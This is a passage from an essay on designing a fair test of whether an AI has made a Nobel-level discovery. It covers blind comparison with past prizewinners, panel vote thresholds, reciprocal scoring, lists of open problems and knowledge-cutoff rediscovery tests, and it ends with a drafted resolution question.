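1. The organisers describe the AI's result, eight prizewinning discoveries from the same field and three near misses, all in the same format. They leave out the names of people, companies and software.
2. Each judge sees every possible pair of the twelve, 66 in all, and picks the more important discovery each time. Every description turns up in 11 pairs, so a judge can't tell from the frequency which one is on trial.
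3. A judge votes yes if she prefers the AI's result to at least two of the eight prizewinners.
4. The result passes if enough judges vote yes.

Requiring the AI's discovery to beat more than two of the eight would reject a lot of work that really won. If a past prize-winning discovery took the place of the AI's, and judges ranked the discoveries consistently, it would be equally likely to beat any number of the other eight, from zero to eight. It would beat at least two in seven of those nine outcomes, and so pass 78% of the time. If it had to beat at least half of the eight, it would pass only 56% of the time.

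The organisers could check the judges with near misses such as the top quark or the first drafts of the human genome, or with candidates from National Geographic's *These 10 Huge Discoveries Should've Been Nobel Prize Winners* (2017). If judges rank these as high as the winners, importance alone doesn't explain who wins. The panel could still settle claim C, that an AI made a discovery of this calibre, but its verdict would be a poor predictor of whether a prize will follow.

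Each discovery also needs to be compared many times. If the 2018 survey covered roughly 90 physics discoveries, each came up in only about 30 pairs. The margin of error on one discovery's share of wins would then be about 18 percentage points either way, which is acceptable for ranking decades but too wide for judging a single result. Fifteen judges using the procedure above would compare the AI's result 165 times, which would cut the margin to about eight points, or somewhat more because one judge's answers tend to be correlated.

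### What the judges already know

Hiding a result's origin from judges works only if few people have heard of the result. AI companies publicise their discoveries heavily, so a judge in the right specialty would probably recognise one. Judges from a neighbouring specialty are less likely to recognise it, but they also know less about why it matters. A sensible compromise is to use judges from the neighbouring specialty, let them question a specialist in writing, and record who guessed the origin. The organisers could then check whether those who guessed voted differently.

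Knowing that an AI was involved could bias a judge for or against a discovery. Some scientists hold shares in AI companies or depend on them for computing power, and others fear for their students' jobs. An AI could judge instead. The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference planned for October 2025, intended AI agents to write and review all the papers alongside human collaborators. But an AI judge that learned from the same papers as the AI that made the discovery may make the same mistakes.

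Hindsight bias is harder to remove. A physicist who compares the neutron with a result from 2027 knows that the neutron led to nuclear reactors, but nobody yet knows what the new result will lead to. Organisers can describe each old discovery as people understood it five years after publication, but physicists will still know about the reactors. This bias puts the AI at a disadvantage, so a pass would be more convincing than a fail.

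The choice of past winners for comparison also matters. Physicists think their field peaked before the Second World War. Clancy reports that chemists and medical researchers rated the second half of the twentieth century above the first. If the organisers drew on the whole history of the prize, an AI's result in physics would therefore face tougher competition than an equally good one in chemistry. Using only winning work from the last 50 years would make the fields more comparable.

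Clancy also warns that scientists' ratings reflect any biases and blind spots their field has about itself. But judging research usually takes a researcher's skills, so there is no obvious group of better judges.

### Deciding by a later vote

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, faced a similar problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI). No event will prove that AGI has arrived, so the institute let its panel of experts decide. In April and May 2026, it asked the panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

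The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panelist voting in 2050 would need to know which definition applied.

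A forecast about discoveries could use the same rule and count an AI's discovery as Nobel-level if most of a panel says so. This is cheap and always gives a definite answer in the end. But someone has to keep the panel going. The institute launched its panel as a three-year project, so the people who would vote on AGI in 2050 may not have joined it yet, and their standards may be quite different from those of today's members.

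Votes of this kind are also easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute misreported one. In another question, it asked what percentage of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030, then presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after critics explained the mistake. The expected share of votes for an outcome can differ greatly from the outcome's probability. For example, someone who is certain that 40% of judges will call a discovery Nobel-level thinks there is no chance that a majority will.

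Experts disagree a great deal, so the size of the required majority can decide the outcome. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Those forecasts were about AI, but there is little reason to expect scientists to agree more about the importance of discoveries. The table shows the chance that a panel of 15 randomly chosen judges says yes, depending on how many experts in the whole field would say yes.

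| Experts in the field who would say yes | At least 8 of 15 judges | At least 10 of 15 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 3% |
| 55% | 65% | 26% |
| 75% | 98% | 85% |

If 55% of the field would accept a discovery as Nobel-level, a panel of 15 judges drawn from the field would probably approve it by simple majority but not by two thirds. Neither threshold is more correct, so the organisers have to choose one before anybody knows which discovery it will affect. Two thirds seems better for a claim this big, because a yes should still hold with a different 15 judges.

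### Rewarding judges for predicting other judges

A panelist who votes carelessly loses nothing, and nobody can pay a forecaster in 2027 for being right about what scientists will think in 2050. As a solution, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters into groups that work separately and paying each forecaster more the closer she comes to predicting another group's median answer. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully, her best strategy is to work out the truth and assume that the other group will find it too.

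To assess an AI's discovery, organisers could ask two panels of physicists to estimate what share of prizewinning discoveries physicists in 2050 will rank below it. They would pay each panel member according to how close her estimate came to the other panel's median, and would have an answer within weeks.

To see whether the incentive works, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2021 in which 1,284 people forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes. They told another that its forecasts would be scored against the answers of a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A control group knew that accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, where lower is better, the reciprocal scoring group had a median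 error score of −0.52, almost the same as the −0.53 of the group scored on real outcomes. The control group scored −0.34. On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the group scored on real outcomes.

This is good evidence that people try harder when they are scored against able forecasters, but weaker evidence for the full method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that the experiment differed from true reciprocal scoring, presumably because participants predicted an expert panel and not a second group that was also predicting them. In a second study by Karger's team, two groups of a dozen proven forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Their estimates converged, but nobody can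 observe what would have happened under policies the country didn't adopt. The review therefore treats that study as a demonstration of how to run the method, not a test of its accuracy.

Karger and colleagues give a small model of the incentive. A forecaster loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth θ and π(f − f̄)² for missing the others' average f̄, where f is her forecast and α and π are how much she cares about each. (They also subtract the cost of her effort.) Her best forecast is then a weighted average of what she believes about the truth and what she expects the others to say:

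f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

If she thinks the others are unbiased, the two estimates are equal and she reports her honest view. Otherwise, she shifts her report toward the answer she expects from them. Suppose a physicist thinks an AI's result will outrank 70% of prizewinning discoveries, but she expects colleagues who distrust AI to say 50%, and she cares three times as much about winning the prize as about telling the truth. She will report (70 + 3 × 50) / 4, or 55%.

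Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should recruit forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has a reason to expect bias. This works for elections and oil prices, but nobody has a record of predicting what scientists will think of a new discovery decades later.

They also consider a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't. She does best to ignore it unless she thinks the others will find it too, so they suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if almost nobody sees a discovery's importance, and each person has only a 1% chance of seeing it, the whole team misses it about 61% of the time. Reciprocal scoring would then reward the one physicist who understood the discovery for keeping quiet.

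A deeper difference from the experiment is that judges who agree a discovery is important may only share a fashion, whereas agreement among forecasters about next week's temperature is evidence about the temperature. In the early 1920s some members of the physics committee were sceptical of relativity, and a scoring rule that rewarded them for predicting one another's judgments would not have made their shared view more accurate.

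### Lists of open problems

Listing problems in advance lets people argue about their importance before a discovery is made, when nobody knows who will gain from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute did this in 2000 with its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude holds up, AI will have done so more than a decade before 2040.

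Mathematics is unusually well suited to listed problems because each problem is an exact statement that a proof either establishes or doesn't. Even so, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires that two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the solution. Experts therefore still make the final decision on whether the proof is correct, though they no longer have to decide whether the problem was worth solving.

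The sciences have fewer exact problems. How high-temperature superconductors work is a famous open question in physics, but two physicists could disagree for years about whether a theory explains them. An organiser could instead ask a model to predict, within 10%, the temperature at which each of five newly made compounds starts to superconduct. Those predictions can be checked, but a model could get them right without explaining anything. The forecaster may have meant either a useful result or an explanation, so the list has to specify which one counts.

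The worst fault of a list of problems is that it leaves out discoveries nobody expected, as Collison and Nielsen's own example shows. Ernest Rutherford suggested in 1920 that something like the neutron existed, and James Chadwick found it in 1932, so a good list from the 1920s could have included it. Few lists would have included the microwave background, which Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson came across in the 1960s while trying to explain unwanted noise in a radio antenna, and which won them a Nobel Prize.

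Such cases are common. Of the ten works that won science prizes from 2024 to 2026, perhaps four answered a question that a list could have stated beforehand: protein structure prediction, neutrinos from beyond the solar system, quantum tunnelling in a circuit large enough to hold, and the mirror-image puzzle that Kenso Soai's reaction helped to solve. MicroRNA, metal-organic frameworks and light-sensitive proteins probably would not have been on any list. Another reader might classify one or two of the ten differently, but a forecaster who relied only on lists would still risk missing about half of the discoveries that matter.

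A list can also contain the wrong questions. Physicists in 1880 might well have asked about the properties of the ether, the medium they thought carried light. The important discovery was that light could be explained without an ether.

Lists are also a poor test of autonomous discovery, because people chose the questions. An AI that solves a listed problem could be an excellent partner, but it hasn't shown that it can find a problem worth solving.

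The list may even make that harder to show. Walter Gilbert, a 1980 chemistry laureate, told Grove he worries that researchers who follow AI models will converge on the same narrow questions. Companies competing to solve a public list of famous problems would converge in much the same way. Solving a listed problem is therefore convincing evidence that a forecast of Nobel-level discovery came true, but an AI that solves none may still have made such a discovery elsewhere. Failing to solve any would count against the forecast only if it was about listed problems.

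### An AI that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test that avoids arguments about importance by using a discovery already accepted as important. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI".

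Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a similar test of whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. In their version, the AI can ask for experiments, and the people running the test provide results only for those that were possible at the time. This matters because many discoveries depend on choosing the right measurement, which a model that only reads can't do.

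General relativity is a demanding example. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind describes Einstein's own account of discovery, in which a jump from experience to basic principles is followed by logical deduction. Zahavy argues that AI is good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proofs, but has no mechanism for the jump. He chose general relativity because there was so little data to find a pattern in. An AI that passed Hassabis's test would be strong evidence against Zahavy's argument.

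The test would be hard to run fairly. Later knowledge could leak in through modern editions of old books, wrongly dated documents or the people running it. An AI might also fail because it had read too little, since there is much less text from before 1911 than today's models are trained on. The 1911 cut-off would also make the task easier, because the AI could read Einstein's 1905 work on special relativity and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, on which he built the general theory.

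*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the need for a model trained only on old data. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that a model has to work out the solution instead of remembering it. This takes far less compute than training a model on old data, but a model that has read about the discovery may still recognise it.

Both approaches also give away part of the discovery. An AI asked to reconcile gravity with special relativity no longer has to notice that the two conflict. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it can't yet know about, to see whether it asks the right questions. He thinks science needs fewer students with perfect marks and more who question what everyone else has missed. His test would still use a discovery that people had already made and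 found important.

The examiners should also limit how many answers an AI can submit. If an AI proposed 10,000 theories of gravity and one was Einstein's, it would not have discovered general relativity in any useful sense, because somebody else would have to pick out the right one. In Stefan Hell's view, a discoverer must recognise what is worthwhile, so one rule could be that the AI submits a single theory and explains how to test it.

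A clean pass would show that an AI can do work of this calibre, but it would not make any forecast of a discovery by a given date come true, because Einstein had already discovered general relativity. The test is therefore suited to checking claims about ability, such as Dario Amodei's, and can only raise or lower confidence in forecasts of an actual discovery.

### Drafting the question

The best available answer combines these methods. Replication establishes that the discovery is correct, comparison with past winners establishes its importance, and judges decide by a vote with a fixed threshold. Lists and knowledge cut-offs would be useful evidence for the judges but not requirements.

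Forecasting questions need careful wording, because even professionals get it wrong. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the share of Metaculus questions that have been annulled at about 8%. When they had an expert check 100 questions written by their own AI system, three needed annulling. In two of those, the source meant to settle the question didn't publish the necessary data. A question about a discovery should therefore name a source that someone is obliged to publish.

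A workable question would be: "Did an AI make, or help people to make, a Nobel-level discovery by the deadline?" Its conditions would be:

- Field: physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine. A mathematical result counts only if it answers a question in one of these.
- Dates: the AI's work and the first public paper or preprint both fall between a start date and a deadline. The start date keeps out old work that becomes important later.
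- Verdict: the judges vote five years after the deadline.
- Candidates: a national science academy with no financial tie to the developers picks at most three discoveries for the judges.
- Judges: the academy draws 15 scientists by lot from neighbouring specialties. None may work for, own shares in or receive money from an AI company, and none may have a rival claim to the discovery.
- Threshold: at least 10 of the 15 prefer the discovery to two or more of eight prizewinning works from the last 50 years, in the blind comparison described above.
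- Replication: two groups that share no staff, funding or AI model with the discoverers have confirmed the result. For a theory, an experiment or observation has confirmed a new prediction.
- Autonomy: at publication, the discoverers give the academy a full record of their instructions to the AI and its replies. From this the academy decides who chose the question, who planned the work and who drew the conclusion.
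- Disputes: an arbiter named in advance decides in writing. Doubt about importance, replication or autonomy means no. The question is annulled only if the judges never meet.

The number of candidates is limited because each additional borderline result gives the judges another chance to make a mistake. In the table above, a discovery that only 40% of the field would accept has about a 3% chance of persuading 10 of 15 judges. If ten such discoveries each went to a separate panel, the chance that at least one passed would be about 29%. With three, it would be about 10%.

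Five years is long enough for other laboratories to repeat most experiments, but far shorter than the 20 years the chemistry committee typically needs to see what a discovery has led to. The panel will therefore miss some discoveries whose importance emerges slowly. It would miss fewer if it waited 20 years, but forecasters would then wait almost as long as for a Nobel.

The conditions about records may meet the most resistance, because companies treat their prompts as trade secrets. But the argument over the enzymes that Anthropic announced in September 2026 showed that, without these records, outsiders can say little about how much of the work an AI did. The panel would also need funding. Organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge already discuss how to fund a prize for AI scientists, and a panel would cost much less than a large prize.

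Jack Clark and Sam Rodriques would need different versions:

| Condition | Clark's forecast | Rodriques's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 20 May 2026, the day of his lecture | 6 October 2025, when his forecast appeared |
| Deadline | 31 May 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Verdict | 31 May 2032 | 31 December 2035 |
| AI's share | At least a partner | Autonomous |

Clark's deadline allows for both April 2027 and "within 12 months". In his version, the AI meets the autonomy condition if it took over at least one of the three tasks. Anthropic's enzymes would fall within his deadline, but the judges would have little to reward unless somebody finds out by 2032 what the enzymes do. A yes from the judges would confirm the discovery he forecast, but not the prize.

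Rodriques's version is harder to pass. The last of his three waves needs no human, so on a strict reading robots would have to do the laboratory work. A fairer rule would let people carry out experiments that the AI chose and designed, because the forecast is mainly about who does the thinking. If the discovery is a treatment for Parkinson's or Alzheimer's, as he thinks it may well be, five years may be too short to run the trials and have a second group repeat them. He could then reasonably ask for a verdict in 2040, as long as he asked before the discovery.

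AlphaFold is a useful test case because it is well known. It is a chemistry result that thousands of laboratories have used and checked. A panel meeting in 2026, five years after the main paper, would almost certainly have recognised it, so the blinding would have failed. It would very probably have met the importance condition anyway. But people did all three tasks in the autonomy condition, so the AI was only a helper and the answer is no under both versions.

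The traders on Manifold could still disagree with that answer, but they would know which condition to dispute. The answer would be yes if an AI had chosen the problem and designed AlphaFold, even if the software were identical.
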